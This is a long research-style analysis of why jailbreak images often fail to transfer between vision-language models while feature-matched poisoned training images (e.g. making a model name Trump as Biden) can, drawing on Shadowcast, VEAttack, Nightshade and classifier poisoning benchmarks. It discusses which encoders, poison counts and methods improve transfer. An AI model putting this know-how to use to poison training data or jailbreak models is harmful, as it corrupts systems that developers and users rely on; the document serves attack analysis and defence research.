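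## Why a failed jailbreak transfer need not mean a failed poison transfer

Jailbreak images have mostly failed on models other than the one they were made with, while poisoned images made with one model have changed the answers of other models trained on them. These findings are compatible because the two kinds of image don't have to do the same thing to the second model. None of the papers on either attack makes this comparison, so the argument for treating them separately is based on how the attacks work rather than on a direct test.

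### The victim learns its own path from features to words

An attacker using a jailbreak image can't change the target model. The image's features have to pass through a connector and a language model that another team has already trained, and the language model has to produce a harmful answer from them. If the target's connector responds to the altered pixels differently from the source model's connector, nothing corrects the difference.

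The victim model trains on the poisoned image, so it learns its own mapping from the doctored photograph's features to the word "Biden", and the source model's mapping doesn't matter. The attacker only needs the victim's encoder to place the doctored photograph, $x_p$, near the photograph of Trump, $x_o$, so that what the victim learns about one also applies to the other. A connector can't easily undo this, because it would have to magnify small differences to separate two pictures with nearly the same features.

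The contrast is clearest between models that share an encoder. Schaeffer and colleagues found that jailbreak images failed to transfer between such models, even when the only other difference was an extra stage of connector training. A feature-matched poison made with one of those models should suit the other equally well, though this is a prediction, not a finding. Xu and colleagues relied on the same reasoning in their successful grey-box attack, computing the altered pixels from LLaVA-1.5's encoder alone.

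### How close the poison stays in another encoder

If the victim has a different encoder, $F'$, we can relate it to the source encoder $F$ by

$$F'(x) = A\,F(x) + e(x)$$

Here $A$ is a fixed matrix that converts the source's features into the victim's as well as a matrix can, and $e(x)$ is whatever the conversion gets wrong for the picture $x$. Any two encoders fit this equation, because $e(x)$ absorbs every error, so the equation assumes nothing about how similar they are. Subtracting the version for $x_o$ from the version for $x_p$ gives

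$$F'(x_p) - F'(x_o) = A\,\big(F(x_p) - F(x_o)\big) + \big(e(x_p) - e(x_o)\big)$$

The length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths, and $A$ can stretch a vector by at most its largest singular value, $\sigma_{\max}(A)$. Therefore

$$\|F'(x_p) - F'(x_o)\| \le \sigma_{\max}(A)\,\|F(x_p) - F(x_o)\| + \|e(x_p) - e(x_o)\|$$

The first term on the right is the distance the attacker has made small, multiplied by the stretch. The second is the residual, which the attacker hasn't controlled.

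If $A$ is a rotation, it preserves lengths, so $\sigma_{\max}(A)$ is 1 and the first term stays as small as it was in the source. This kind of mismatch therefore doesn't weaken a poison, although it makes a fixed change to the features ineffective in the proof from *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*.

The distance in the victim can depend heavily on the residual, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the clean photographs of Biden and Trump lie 40 apart in both encoders, and feature matching cuts this distance to 4 in the source. If $A$ is a rotation and the residual is 25, the distance in the victim is between $25 - 4 = 21$ and $25 + 4 = 29$. The alteration has then closed nine-tenths of the gap in the source, but only between about a quarter and a half of it in the victim. With no residual, the distance in the victim would also be 4.

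Whether 29 is close enough depends on how far apart photographs of Trump lie in the victim's feature space. If two photographs typically lie 30 apart, the poison is about as close to $x_o$ as another picture of Trump. If they typically lie 10 apart, the poison is well outside the group. Direction also matters, because the poison could be 29 away from $x_o$ in a direction where no real photograph of Trump lies.

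### Quirks of the source encoder

The residual can be large even if the two encoders agree almost perfectly about ordinary photographs. The attacker searches for the pixel changes that move $F$ furthest towards Trump within a tight limit, and this search favours changes that exploit quirks of $F$ and may have no effect on another encoder. In the example, a change with no effect on the victim's encoder would leave the distance at 40, which implies a residual between 36 and 44.

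Some encoders seem to have more of these quirks than others. *VEAttack* (2025) computes attack images using only a model's vision encoder. Images computed on the encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL did little damage to other models' captions, even when each pixel could change by up to 16/255, twice the limit in *Shadowcast*. The researchers suspect that these two encoders had developed features specialized to their own models.

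*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of images that get AI agents to break price limits, reports rounded, preliminary success rates of 82% on a CLIP encoder, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. We would expect this gradual decline if the residual grows as encoders become less alike. Using two source models also raised the success rate on GPT-4o, from 13% with Qwen-VL alone and 16% with LLaVA-1.6 alone to 41% with both, perhaps because a change that works on two encoders depends less on the quirks of either. Schaeffer and colleagues saw no such gain from eight source models unless the models were near-copies of the target, which suggests that something besides the encoder limits the transfer of jailbreak images.

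### Many weak pushes

Each jailbreak image has to succeed by itself, however many the attacker tries, whereas a poisoner can contribute dozens or hundreds of images whose effects on the victim's parameters add up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each poison pushes the victim by 1 towards the attacker's answer and by 5 in a random direction. In a single image, the random push is much larger than the useful one. Over 100 poisons, the useful pushes add up to 100, while the random ones partly cancel and add up to only about $5 \times \sqrt{100} = 50$.

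An effect too weak for a jailbreak could still matter for poisoning. Bailey and colleagues' image, for example, made BLIP-2 only slightly more likely to produce the attacker's sentence. That is useless to an attacker who needs the whole sentence immediately, but an equally small influence from each of 200 training examples might be enough to poison a model.

The random pushes cancel only if they are independent. If every poison exploits the same quirk of the source encoder, their errors will be similar and will add up too. Some poisons work against the attacker even on the source model. When Jian and Yang ranked their red-car poisons by expected effect, a training step on the lowest-ranked ones strengthened that model's preference for the right answer.

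### One name or a hundred requests

Each of Schaeffer and colleagues' images had to draw harmful answers to about 100 new requests. The Trump poison has to change one name.

Even on a single model, whether an attack counts as a success can depend on the goal used to judge it. *VisInject* (2026) reports that its altered images affected 100% of the responses from Qwen2.5-VL-3B but produced the attacker's chosen phrase in only 0.41% of them.

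Images that only have to make a caption wrong can transfer well, even to commercial models. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) describes images made on ALBEF, an older open model, that succeeded about 67% of the time on both Claude-3.5 and GPT-4o. An attack counted as a success if CLIP rated the new caption a poor enough match for the picture. A poison has to do more, because it must produce a particular wrong answer. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) comes closer, with images that made GPT-4o describe a monkey as a baseball player and Claude-3.5 report a sitting cat that wasn't there. These are hand-picked examples, so they are weak evidence of how often the method works.

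Poisoning is harder than jailbreaking in at least one respect. A poisoned model has to make its mistake on photographs the attacker has never seen, while a jailbreaker always shows the model the same picture.

### Reasons to expect poisons to fail too

Research on image classifiers suggests that the two kinds of transfer go together. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) altered every picture in a training set until a standard ResNet-50 classifier assigned it to a wrong class, then labelled it with that class. The whole set looked mislabelled to a person, but a classifier trained only on it got 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures right, where guessing would get 10%. The tiny alterations evidently contained real information about the classes.

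Ilyas and colleagues then trained five classifier designs on such a set. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial images. They add that Preetum Nakkiran had made alterations that did not transfer and could not be used to train a good classifier. If the same holds for vision-language models, images that fail against a second model when it is in use will also be poor poisons for training it.

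This objection is serious for images that fail because the second encoder doesn't respond to them. It is weaker for jailbreak images because they can fail at the connector even when both encoders respond identically, and an image classifier has no separately trained connector. Ilyas and colleagues also relabelled the entire training set, while a poisoner controls a few per cent of it. Their result suggests a better warning sign than a failed jailbreak. If a second model shows no sign of detecting Trump in the doctored photograph of Biden, the photograph will probably be a poor poison for that model.

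A partial match may also teach the victim much less than the distances suggest. If the victim still recognizes Biden in the doctored photograph, it already gives the caption "Joe Biden" a high probability, so training on that caption changes it very little. The usual training loss for a word is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to that word, and the gradient on the word's score is proportional to $1 - p$. At $p = 0.99$ the gradient is a hundredth of its maximum, and most of it probably strengthens the model's recognition of Biden. The effect of a poison could therefore stay near zero until the match is close enough that the victim no longer confidently recognizes Biden. In the invented example, a distance of 29 might not be close enough.

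The clean training data can also outweigh weak poisons. Jian and Yang's theory of preference training expresses this as a condition. Let $\bar\psi_p$ be the average push of a poison towards the attacker's answer at the start of training, $\bar\psi_c$ the average push of a clean example, and $\rho$ the number of poisons per clean example. The average over the whole mixture is

$$A_0 = \frac{\bar\psi_c + \rho\,\bar\psi_p}{1 + \rho}$$

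Their proof guarantees that the model will come to prefer the wrong answer, on average over the attacker's own pictures of the target, if $A_0$ exceeds a threshold $\kappa$. When the clean data alone falls short of that threshold, this requires both

$$\bar\psi_p > \kappa \qquad \text{and} \qquad \rho > \frac{\kappa - \bar\psi_c}{\bar\psi_p - \kappa}$$

Suppose $\kappa$ is 1 and the clean data is neutral, so $\bar\psi_c$ is 0. Poisons with an average push of 21 then need a rate above 5% to meet the condition, and poisons with an average push of 6 need a rate above 20%. If the average push is 1 or less, no number of poisons meets the condition, because the average over all the data can't rise above 1. If the clean data pushes the other way by 1, poisons with an average push of 21 need a rate above 10%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so poisons that don't meet it may still work.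 Still, it gives a reason not to assume that weak poisons will succeed if the attacker adds enough of them.

The closeness bound also doesn't apply to the poisons with the best evidence of transfer. Jian and Yang's poisons depend on the whole source model, so a mismatch in the connector or language model could weaken them. A pure rotation of the features wouldn't weaken them, because the method aligns two gradients from the same model and the rotation turns both. Real models may differ in other ways, though. Accumulation and the narrower goal are therefore better explanations than closeness for why these poisons transferred when jailbreak images didn't. Feature matching mostly failed on Qwen3-VL-2B even with the model's own encoder, where the residual is zero by definition.

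### Testing both kinds of image on the same models

To compare jailbreak and poison transfer properly, a study would have to make both kinds of image on the same source models and test them on the same targets. No known study has done this with vision-language models.

The closest work is on older and simpler classifiers, such as those that tell handwritten eights from nines. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) tested both use-time attacks and poisons. Both transferred better when the gradients of the source and target pointed in similar directions, which means the same small change would harm both models. But use-time attacks transferred best from strongly regularized models, which are kept simple during training, while poisons generally transferred best from models with about the same regularization as the target. A source that is poor for one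 kind of attack may therefore be good for the other. These poisons made up as much as 20% of the training data and were meant to raise the overall error rate, so the results are only a rough guide to poisons that teach a model one false name.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* has part of the right design for vision-language models. It tests encoder-only and whole-model attacks on the same targets, some with encoders similar to the source's and some with very different ones. But it uses CLIP as the source for the encoder-only attacks and BLIP-2 for the whole-model attacks, so any difference in their results could come from the source model. It also attacks models after training, without poisoning their training data.

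The Prismatic models would suit a full comparison because their parts are interchangeable. Researchers could make jailbreak images and feature-matched poisons on each source model, with the same pixel limit for both. They would show every target the jailbreak images and an ordinary picture, and compare its answers. Before any training, they would show each target the poisoned photographs and ask who is in them, to check whether its encoder responds to the alterations. They would then train one copy of each target on the poisons and another on the same photographs without the alterations.

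If the argument from closeness is right, the poisons should work on targets that share the source's encoder, even where the jailbreak images fail. On other targets, their success should depend on how close the doctored photographs are to photographs of Trump in the target's own features. If the poisons instead work only where the jailbreak images do, the failures Schaeffer and colleagues found would be strong evidence against poison transfer as well.

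## What shared and related vision encoders explain

The relationship between the source and victim encoders largely determines how close a feature-matched poison stays to its target in the victim's feature space. The two encoders may be the same network, one may have been trained using the other, or two teams may have trained them separately.

### The same frozen encoder

If the source and victim share a frozen encoder and prepare images identically, the feature match necessarily carries over. *VEAttack* tested how much the features then affect the answers of three finished models with CLIP encoders. It changed each colour value by at most 4/255 to push CLIP's features away from those of the original picture, the opposite of feature matching. A standard caption score, which measures agreement with human-written captions, fell from 79.7 to 3.7 on OpenFlamingo-9B, from 115.5 to 7.1 on the 7-billion-parameter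 LLaVA-1.5 and from 119.2 to 6.5 on the 13-billion-parameter version. Question answering suffered less, perhaps because a question often hints at its own answer. Average accuracy on VQAv2, a general set of questions about pictures, fell from 66.2% to 36.3%.

The connector can't hide such damage if it is a single matrix $W$. For a change $\Delta v$ in the features,

$$\sigma_{\min}(W)\,\|\Delta v\| \;\le\; \|\Delta v\,W\| \;\le\; \sigma_{\max}(W)\,\|\Delta v\|$$

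where $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the least and the most that $W$ can stretch a vector. The *VEAttack* researchers measured a $\sigma_{\min}$ of about 0.6 in LLaVA-1.5, so a change of length 10 would leave the connector with a length of at least 6. That guarantee is less secure than it looks, because LLaVA-1.5's connector has two layers and the proof covers only one. A poison depends on the right-hand side instead, since the attacker wants two pictures to stay close together.

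Models that seem to share an encoder may not share it exactly. CLIP's large encoder, ViT-L/14, divides an image into squares 14 pixels wide, so a 224-pixel image gives 16 × 16 = 256 feature vectors and a 336-pixel image gives 24 × 24 = 576. *Grounding-Driven Attack* lists ViT-L/14 for both OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5, and uses the same encoder to make its images. Yet the images led to wrong captions 99.8% of the time on OpenFlamingo and only 55.4% on LLaVA-1.5.

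One likely reason for the gap is that the standard LLaVA-1.5 uses the 336-pixel version of the encoder. If the researchers made their images on the 224-pixel version, only OpenFlamingo used exactly the same encoder. But OpenFlamingo is also a weaker model, which mislabelled 54% of unaltered pictures in another of their tests, so the encoder may not explain the whole gap.

### How EVA descends from CLIP

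CLIP and EVA, the two encoder families in the *Shadowcast* experiments, are linked because EVA was trained to predict CLIP's features. In *EVA*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2022) hid 40% of each image and trained a network with a billion parameters to predict, from the visible part, the features CLIP would have produced for the hidden patches. Training made 150 passes over 29.6 million images.

Write $C$ for CLIP's encoder, $E$ for EVA and $\tilde{x}$ for the photograph $x$ with squares hidden. Apart from a normalization step, training adjusts $E$ and a linear layer $W$ to maximize

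$$\cos\big(W\,E(\tilde{x}),\; C(x)\big)$$

This is close to the equation in the closeness argument, $F'(x) = A\,F(x) + e(x)$, with EVA as the source, CLIP as the victim and $W$ in place of $A$. In effect, Fang and colleagues trained EVA to keep the residual $e(x)$ small, at least in direction.

Fang and colleagues built EVA-CLIP, the encoder in MiniGPT-4, by initializing its vision encoder from EVA and its text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, then training the two together on captioned web images.

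EVA learned to imitate CLIP, which makes transfer between them plausible but doesn't guarantee it. That training used ordinary photographs and didn't require EVA to respond as CLIP does to tiny computed changes in an image. EVA also has more than three times as many parameters as the CLIP encoder it learned from, so it may compute similar features differently.

### Images made on CLIP and on robust versions of it

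*VEAttack* tested whether image changes computed on CLIP also affect other encoders. It also computed changes on TeCoA and FARE, two versions of CLIP that other teams had trained further on altered images to make them less sensitive to small changes. The table gives caption scores, and lower scores mean more damage.

| Encoder used to make the images | LLaVA-1.5 with ordinary CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
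|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 115.5 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| Ordinary CLIP | 3.7 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.1 | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

Poisoned images made using ordinary CLIP cut MiniGPT-4's score by 43%, but mPLUG-Owl2's and Qwen-VL's by only 5% to 6%. The larger drop is consistent with MiniGPT-4's use of EVA-CLIP, an encoder related to CLIP. Qwen-VL's score fell little even though its encoder, a much larger model called bigG, is also a CLIP-type model.

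Images made on FARE did far more damage, cutting MiniGPT-4's score by 90.8%, mPLUG-Owl2's by 33.5% and Qwen-VL's by 27%. The researchers' explanation is that a robust encoder is unaffected by superficial changes, so an attack on it has to alter something that other encoders also respond to. In the closeness argument, this means that less of the alteration ends up in the residual. However, the tests on these three models allowed changes of up to 16/255, which made the attack easier. The attack also only needed to spoil a caption, so the result doesn't show that a feature-matched poison would benefit as much from being made on FARE.

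Results for FARE and ordinary CLIP show that a shared origin does not reliably predict transfer. FARE began as CLIP, and LLaVA-1.5 still writes good captions with it. But images made on ordinary CLIP had almost no effect on LLaVA-1.5 with FARE (100.4 against 102.4), while images made on FARE lowered the score of the version with ordinary CLIP from 115.5 to 38.7. Two encoders can therefore respond similarly to ordinary photographs but differently to altered ones, and transfer in one direction is weak evidence of transfer in the other. FARE is an extreme case, since its developers trained it to resist this kind of change.

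The researchers also measured directly how far each altered picture's features moved from the original's over 100 optimization steps. Images made on FARE moved ordinary CLIP's features a long way, while images made on ordinary CLIP barely moved FARE's. This is close to the measurement missing from the *Shadowcast* results, but it records movement away from the original picture rather than towards a target. It covers only versions of CLIP, not EVA, SigLIP or InternViT (the encoder of the InternVL models).

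### Whether EVA-based models are easier targets

If EVA inherited CLIP's weaknesses, images made on CLIP should work better on an EVA-based model than on models with unrelated encoders. *Grounding-Driven Attack* allows this comparison by testing the same CLIP-made images on BLIP-2, which uses EVA-CLIP, and on several newer models. The pixel limit averaged 8/255. In the labelling task, the models sorted small CIFAR-10 pictures into ten classes.

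| Model attacked | Vision encoder | Wrong captions | Labelling errors, unaltered | Labelling errors, altered | Correct labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 55.4% | 7.2% | 65.2% | 63% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 38.6% | 28.4% | 84.0% | 78% |
| InternVL3 | InternViT | 41.2% | 17.2% | 67.4% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen's own encoder | 39.0% | 9.6% | 51.0% | 46% |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | 33.2% | 13.4% | 54.6% | 48% |

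The last column shows the estimated share of initially correct labels that the attack turned into errors, calculated with the same correction as for the video-game task in *Shadowcast*.

BLIP-2 did about as badly on captions as InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL. On labels, however, it lost 78% of its correct answers, compared with 46% to 61% for the three models below it in the table. But BLIP-2 also lost more than LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder is closer to the source, so it may just be a fragile model. The version tested had a small language model of 2.7 billion parameters.

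There is little sign of a family advantage in the opposite direction either. The researchers made another set of images using the whole BLIP-2 model, and these led to wrong captions 28.4% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and 23.0% to 26.8% of the time on InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL. Across these results and the MiniGPT-4 result, the measured benefit of the link between CLIP and EVA ranges from large to almost none. The family history makes the *Shadowcast* results easier to believe, but it isn't enough to predict how strong the transfer should be.

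### Encoders with separate histories

When two encoders have no common ancestor, only experiments can show whether images transfer. *Grounding-Driven Attack* kept LLaVA-1.5 as the target and varied the encoder used to make the images. The match score in the table uses several versions of CLIP to measure how well the resulting captions fit the original pictures. Captions of unaltered pictures scored 0.3151.

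| Source encoder | How it learned | Wrong captions | Match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Pictures with text | 55.4% | 0.2971 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Pictures with text | 36.6% | 0.3104 |
| SigLIP | Pictures with text | 34.2% | 0.3116 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 19.6% | 0.3161 |

The 19.6% success rate for DINOv2 probably does not reflect transfer. Its match score is slightly better than the score for unaltered pictures, so the poisoned images seem to have done no harm. A vision-language model judged whether each caption fitted the picture, and it presumably rejects some captions of unaltered pictures too. The paper does not report how often that happens, but one older method that left the match score unchanged still had a 17.6% success rate. If the true baseline is about 17%, the corrected rates are roughly 46% for CLIP ViT-L/14, 24% for CLIP ViT-B/16, 21% for SigLIP and 3% for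 DINOv2.

SigLIP did nearly as well as CLIP ViT-B/16, which OpenAI trained alongside LLaVA-1.5's encoder, so a similar kind of training may matter more than a common developer. SigLIP and CLIP both learned to match images with text, so they may have learned to detect the same features, while DINOv2 learned without any text. But the encoders also differ in size, and one example of each kind isn't enough to rule out other explanations.

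Both papers try to explain weak transfer by comparing how encoders process unaltered pictures, with limited success. *Grounding-Driven Attack* marks the fifth of each picture that is most important to each model, then measures how much these areas overlap between models. SigLIP and CLIP ViT-L/14 shared 15.6% of their combined area, barely more than the 11% or so expected from two fifths chosen at random. This overlap evidently doesn't predict transfer, because LLaVA-1.5 and CLIP ViT-L/14 shared only 11.2%, even though poisoned images made on CLIP ViT-L/14 transferred best to LLaVA-1.5.

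*VEAttack* plots features from the encoders of LLaVA-1.5, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL and finds that each encoder's features form their own cluster. It gives this as a reason why altered images don't transfer between the encoders. But an exact copy of CLIP with rotated features could also form a separate cluster, and feature-matched poisons would transfer to it without loss.

### The encoders in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5

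Jian and Yang's poisons for preference training came from Qwen3-VL-2B and worked no better on Qwen3-VL-8B than on the InternVL3.5 models. This doesn't count against the encoder explanation, because the two Qwen models have different encoders. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the 2- and 4-billion-parameter models start from an encoder with 300 million parameters, and the larger models use one with 400 million by default. Both encoders belong to the family introduced in *SigLIP 2* (2025), a successor to SigLIP.

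Later training moved the two encoders further from their starting points. After a first stage in which only the connector changed, the Qwen team trained every part of each model, including the encoder, on about 2.1 trillion tokens of text and images. Even if two models had begun with identical encoders, their encoders would have differed after this training. *SigLIP 2*, by contrast, tests the encoder inside vision-language models while keeping it frozen, and reports that freezing has essentially no effect on quality. Developers can therefore reasonably train the encoder or freeze it, so a victim model built on a public encoder may or may not still match it.

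The transfer from Qwen3-VL-2B to Qwen3-VL-8B is therefore a test between related encoders, and the lack of an advantage within the model family is weak evidence against the closeness argument. The InternVL3.5 results may be more informative. InternVL3.5 probably uses InternViT, as its predecessor InternVL3 does, although Jian and Yang don't name any of their models' encoders. If it does, their poisons transferred between encoders with no obvious common origin, which *Shadowcast* did not test.

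That wouldn't prove that the encoders caused the transfer, because gradient alignment also uses the source's language model. Qwen3-VL is built on the Qwen3 language models, which other developers can reuse. If the two InternVL3.5 victims also contain a Qwen3 language model, part of the transfer could come from the shared language model. Repeating the test on victims with the same encoder but different language models would show how much of the transfer does.

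The design of Qwen3-VL may also explain why feature matching failed on Qwen3-VL-2B when it used the model's own encoder. In LLaVA, the language model receives one set of features from the encoder. Qwen3-VL also uses DeepStack, which adds features from three levels of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. A doctored photograph of Biden whose final features match Trump's could still have features like Biden's at the other levels, so the language model would receive conflicting information.

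The DeepStack explanation is a guess, because Jian and Yang don't specify which features their baseline matched. Another explanation is that training changed the encoder and undid the match. This seems less likely because they trained small sets of added weights whose listed positions appear to be in the language model, which would have left the encoder fixed. Measuring the distance between the doctored picture and its target at each level would test the DeepStack explanation without any training.

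### Commercial models

Companies such as OpenAI and Google don't publish their models' encoders, so outsiders can't tell whether they are related to CLIP. Nevertheless, *Grounding-Driven Attack* reports that images made on three CLIP encoders at once produced wrong captions 80.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 81.7% on GPT-5.4 and 66.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Here too, there is no baseline for unaltered pictures, but the rates are so high that the images almost certainly had some effect.

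In the labelling task, images made on a single CLIP encoder raised GPT-4o's error rate from 2.2% to 32.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 8.0% to 31.8%. In a separate medical test, GPT-4.1 gave the wrong diagnosis for 61% of 100 altered chest X-rays. That figure is hard to interpret because the researchers don't report how often the model misdiagnosed the unaltered X-rays.

These results make it unlikely that a private encoder alone protects a model from altered images. They are weaker evidence about poisoning, because any wrong caption or label counted as a successful attack, regardless of which direction the features moved.

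### Why sharing an encoder didn't help jailbreak images

Schaeffer and colleagues found that jailbreak images failed to transfer even between models with the same encoder. This seems to contradict *VEAttack*, in which an attack made three CLIP-based models fail almost completely. *Grounding-Driven Attack* helps to reconcile the two results by distinguishing between changing a victim model's features and changing its answer. A shared encoder guarantees that an image changes the victim's features, but the image transfers only if those features then change the victim's answer.

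If the vision encoder's features no longer describe the picture, almost any connector and language model will produce a wrong caption. A jailbreak image has to produce a much more specific response, which another model may not give to the same features.

Even within a single model, images computed through the whole model can lose much of their effect when the task changes. *VEAttack* reports that images computed this way to spoil LLaVA-1.5's captions lowered its caption score from 115.5 to 13.1, while images computed to spoil its answers to questions lowered the same score only to 58.5. Images computed on the encoder alone lowered it to 7.1, although they weren't designed for captions. Feature-matched poisons are also computed on the encoder alone, and training on them accomplishes the second step.

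Similarity between encoders can't explain every difference between poisons, however. The junk-food poisons from InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2 did not do equally well despite their related encoders, and Jian and Yang's results varied by task even for the same pairs of models. Two encoders may respond alike to changes in one concept and differently to changes in another, so a single similarity score would miss such differences. Researchers would have to measure similarity separately for each pair of concepts, using the poisoned images.

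## How poison transfer holds up under realistic conditions

Most poisoning experiments on vision-language models used a few thousand training examples and a frozen encoder, and varied one condition at a time. A real attacker may face a much larger dataset, unknown image processing and an encoder that trains along with the rest of the model. Researchers have studied these problems for longer in image classifiers, where attacks succeeded far less often under standard tests than originally reported.

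### Image classifiers

Feature matching works well on a classifier that the attacker can inspect, but *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* found that it works poorly on others. In the main experiment, each victim network kept a frozen feature extractor and trained only its last layer on 500 CIFAR-10 images. Five of these were ship images altered to make the network classify one particular frog image as a ship. The researchers crafted the altered images using 18 networks of six designs at once, then tested them on new networks of those designs and two others. Feature matching did not succeed more than 50% of the time on any design.

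Their alternative, the polytope attack, surrounds the frog instead of matching it. It alters the five ships $x_1, \dots, x_5$ until the frog's features are a weighted average of theirs:

$$\phi(x_t) = \sum_{j=1}^{5} c_j\,\phi(x_j), \qquad c_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{5} c_j = 1$$

Here $\phi$ is the feature extractor and $x_t$ is the frog. Let $w \cdot \phi(x) + b$ be the margin by which the last layer prefers "ship" to "frog". If training makes this margin positive for all five poisons, it must be positive for the frog too:

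$$w \cdot \phi(x_t) + b = \sum_{j=1}^{5} c_j\,\big(w \cdot \phi(x_j) + b\big) > 0$$

The frog image's features can lie anywhere among those of the poisoned images, so the attack tolerates larger differences between the source model's features and the victim model's. It succeeded about half the time or more on most victim models. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 25.5/255, about three times the limit Xu and colleagues used in *Shadowcast*.

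In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues re-created several published attacks and then changed one condition at a time. When the victim had a different design from the source, the success rate of feature matching fell from 92% to 4%, and that of the polytope attack fell from 88% to 16%. Part of the polytope attack's drop came from computing its poisons on one network instead of 18.

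They also built a common benchmark with 2,500 CIFAR-10 training images, a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel, and a frozen feature extractor trained on different images. The table compares results on the network the attacker used with results on two architectures the attacker had not seen.

| Attack | Source networks | Poisons | Success on the attacker's network | Success on unseen networks |
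|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | One | 25 | 22% | 7% |
| Feature matching | One | 250 | 93% | 17% |
| Feature matching | Several | 250 | 79% | 69% |
| Polytope | One | 25 | 33% | 7% |
| Polytope | One | 250 | 49% | 5% |
| Polytope | Several | 250 | 47% | 37% |
| Bullseye Polytope | One | 25 | 85% | 8.5% |

Some of the 7% is probably due to chance. The unseen networks misclassified about 23% of ordinary test pictures, so if those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 2.5% of targets would end up in the attacker's class without any poisoning. Another table in the same paper gives even lower success rates on unseen networks, 3.5% for feature matching and 4.5% for the polytope attack. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) describes a version of the polytope attack that moves the target towards the centre of the poisons, and reports about 50% higher success than the original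 on some victims. In the benchmark, this version did far better than the original on the attacker's own network but hardly better on other networks.

With 250 poisons, using several source networks raised feature matching's success rate on unseen networks from 17% to 69%, and this older method then beat the polytope attack. However, 250 poisons is a tenth of the training data, and the test would be easier if the source networks included the victims' designs.

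Classifier results are an imperfect guide to *Shadowcast*, because the classifier attacks each target one exact picture. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target picture left to right, the success rate of feature matching fell to 7%. *Shadowcast* spread its poisons over many photographs of Trump and tested on new ones, so its attack can't depend on one picture to the same extent. The classifier results still show that a high score on the attacker's own network is a poor predictor of success on others.

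### Image generators

Poisons transfer much better between text-to-image models. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reversed the direction of the false association. The attacker takes a photograph of a dog with a true caption and alters it until its features resemble a cat's. A model trained on enough of these pairs generates a cat when a user asks for a dog. The alteration is necessary, because an unaltered photograph with the same caption would teach the model to generate dogs.

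The researchers trained one model from scratch on a million image-text pairs (LD-CC) and updated three existing models with 100,000 pairs each. They added 200 poisoned samples per attacked concept and scored the results with a CLIP classifier.

| Source model | LD-CC as victim | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion XL | DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LD-CC | 96% | 76% | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 87% | 87% | 78% | 86% |
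| Stable Diffusion XL | 90% | 85% | 91% | 90% |
| DeepFloyd | 87% | 81% | 80% | 90% |

The attack succeeds 91% of the time on average when the source and victim models match, and 83% when they differ. A picture counts as a success if the classifier assigns it to any wrong concept, not just the one the attacker wanted, but clean models made such errors less than 8% of the time. This is strong evidence that feature-matched training images can work across different model designs.

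Poisons that transfer between image generators may not transfer equally well between vision-language models. Shan and colleagues tried to filter out their poisons with an alignment model, which, like CLIP, scores how well a caption fits an image. The filter missed more than half of them, and the researchers conclude that the alterations had little effect on that model's features. They suggest that image generators learn to reconstruct fine detail, while alignment models learn what an image is about. If so, image generators may share weaknesses that are absent from the CLIP-like encoders used in LLaVA-1.5 and similar models.

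### Whether the count or the share matters

Xu and colleagues got strong effects from 50 poisons in 3,500 clean examples, or 1.4%. LLaVA-1.5's full instruction set has about 665,000 examples. Fifty poisons would be 0.0075% of that set, and matching the original share would take 9,500. Collecting thousands of suitable photographs and getting them into the dataset would be harder than computing the poisons, which would take about nine and a half days at the 86 seconds per image that Xu and colleagues report on a single mid-range graphics card.

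Whether an attacker needs 50 or 9,500 depends on how clean examples dilute the poisons. Jian and Yang's theory of preference training offers a way to think about this. To a first approximation, each training step shifts the model towards the attacker's answer by the step size $\eta$ times the average push of the examples. With $N$ clean examples, $K$ poisons and $B$ examples per step, one pass takes $(N+K)/B$ steps. The total shift is then

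$$\eta \cdot \frac{N+K}{B} \cdot \frac{N\bar\psi_c + K\bar\psi_p}{N+K} = \frac{\eta}{B}\left(N\bar\psi_c + K\bar\psi_p\right)$$

where $\bar\psi_c$ and $\bar\psi_p$ are the average pushes of a clean example and a poison. If the clean data is neutral about Trump, $\bar\psi_c$ is 0 and $N$ drops out, so 50 poisons push equally hard in either dataset. Clean photographs of Trump with his right name push back, so the attacker needs more poisons as these become more common. The approximation gets worse over a long training run, which favours the defender.

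Results from image generators are consistent with this. When Shan and colleagues added clean images related to the attacked concept, the number of poisons needed for 90% success rose in proportion, averaging 2% of the clean data on that concept regardless of the size of the rest of the dataset. Few training images show any one concept, so a small number of poisons can be enough. Earlier training on clean data gave little protection. The three existing models had already been trained on an average of 986,000 clean examples per concept, but 200 poisons in the update still changed the images they generated.

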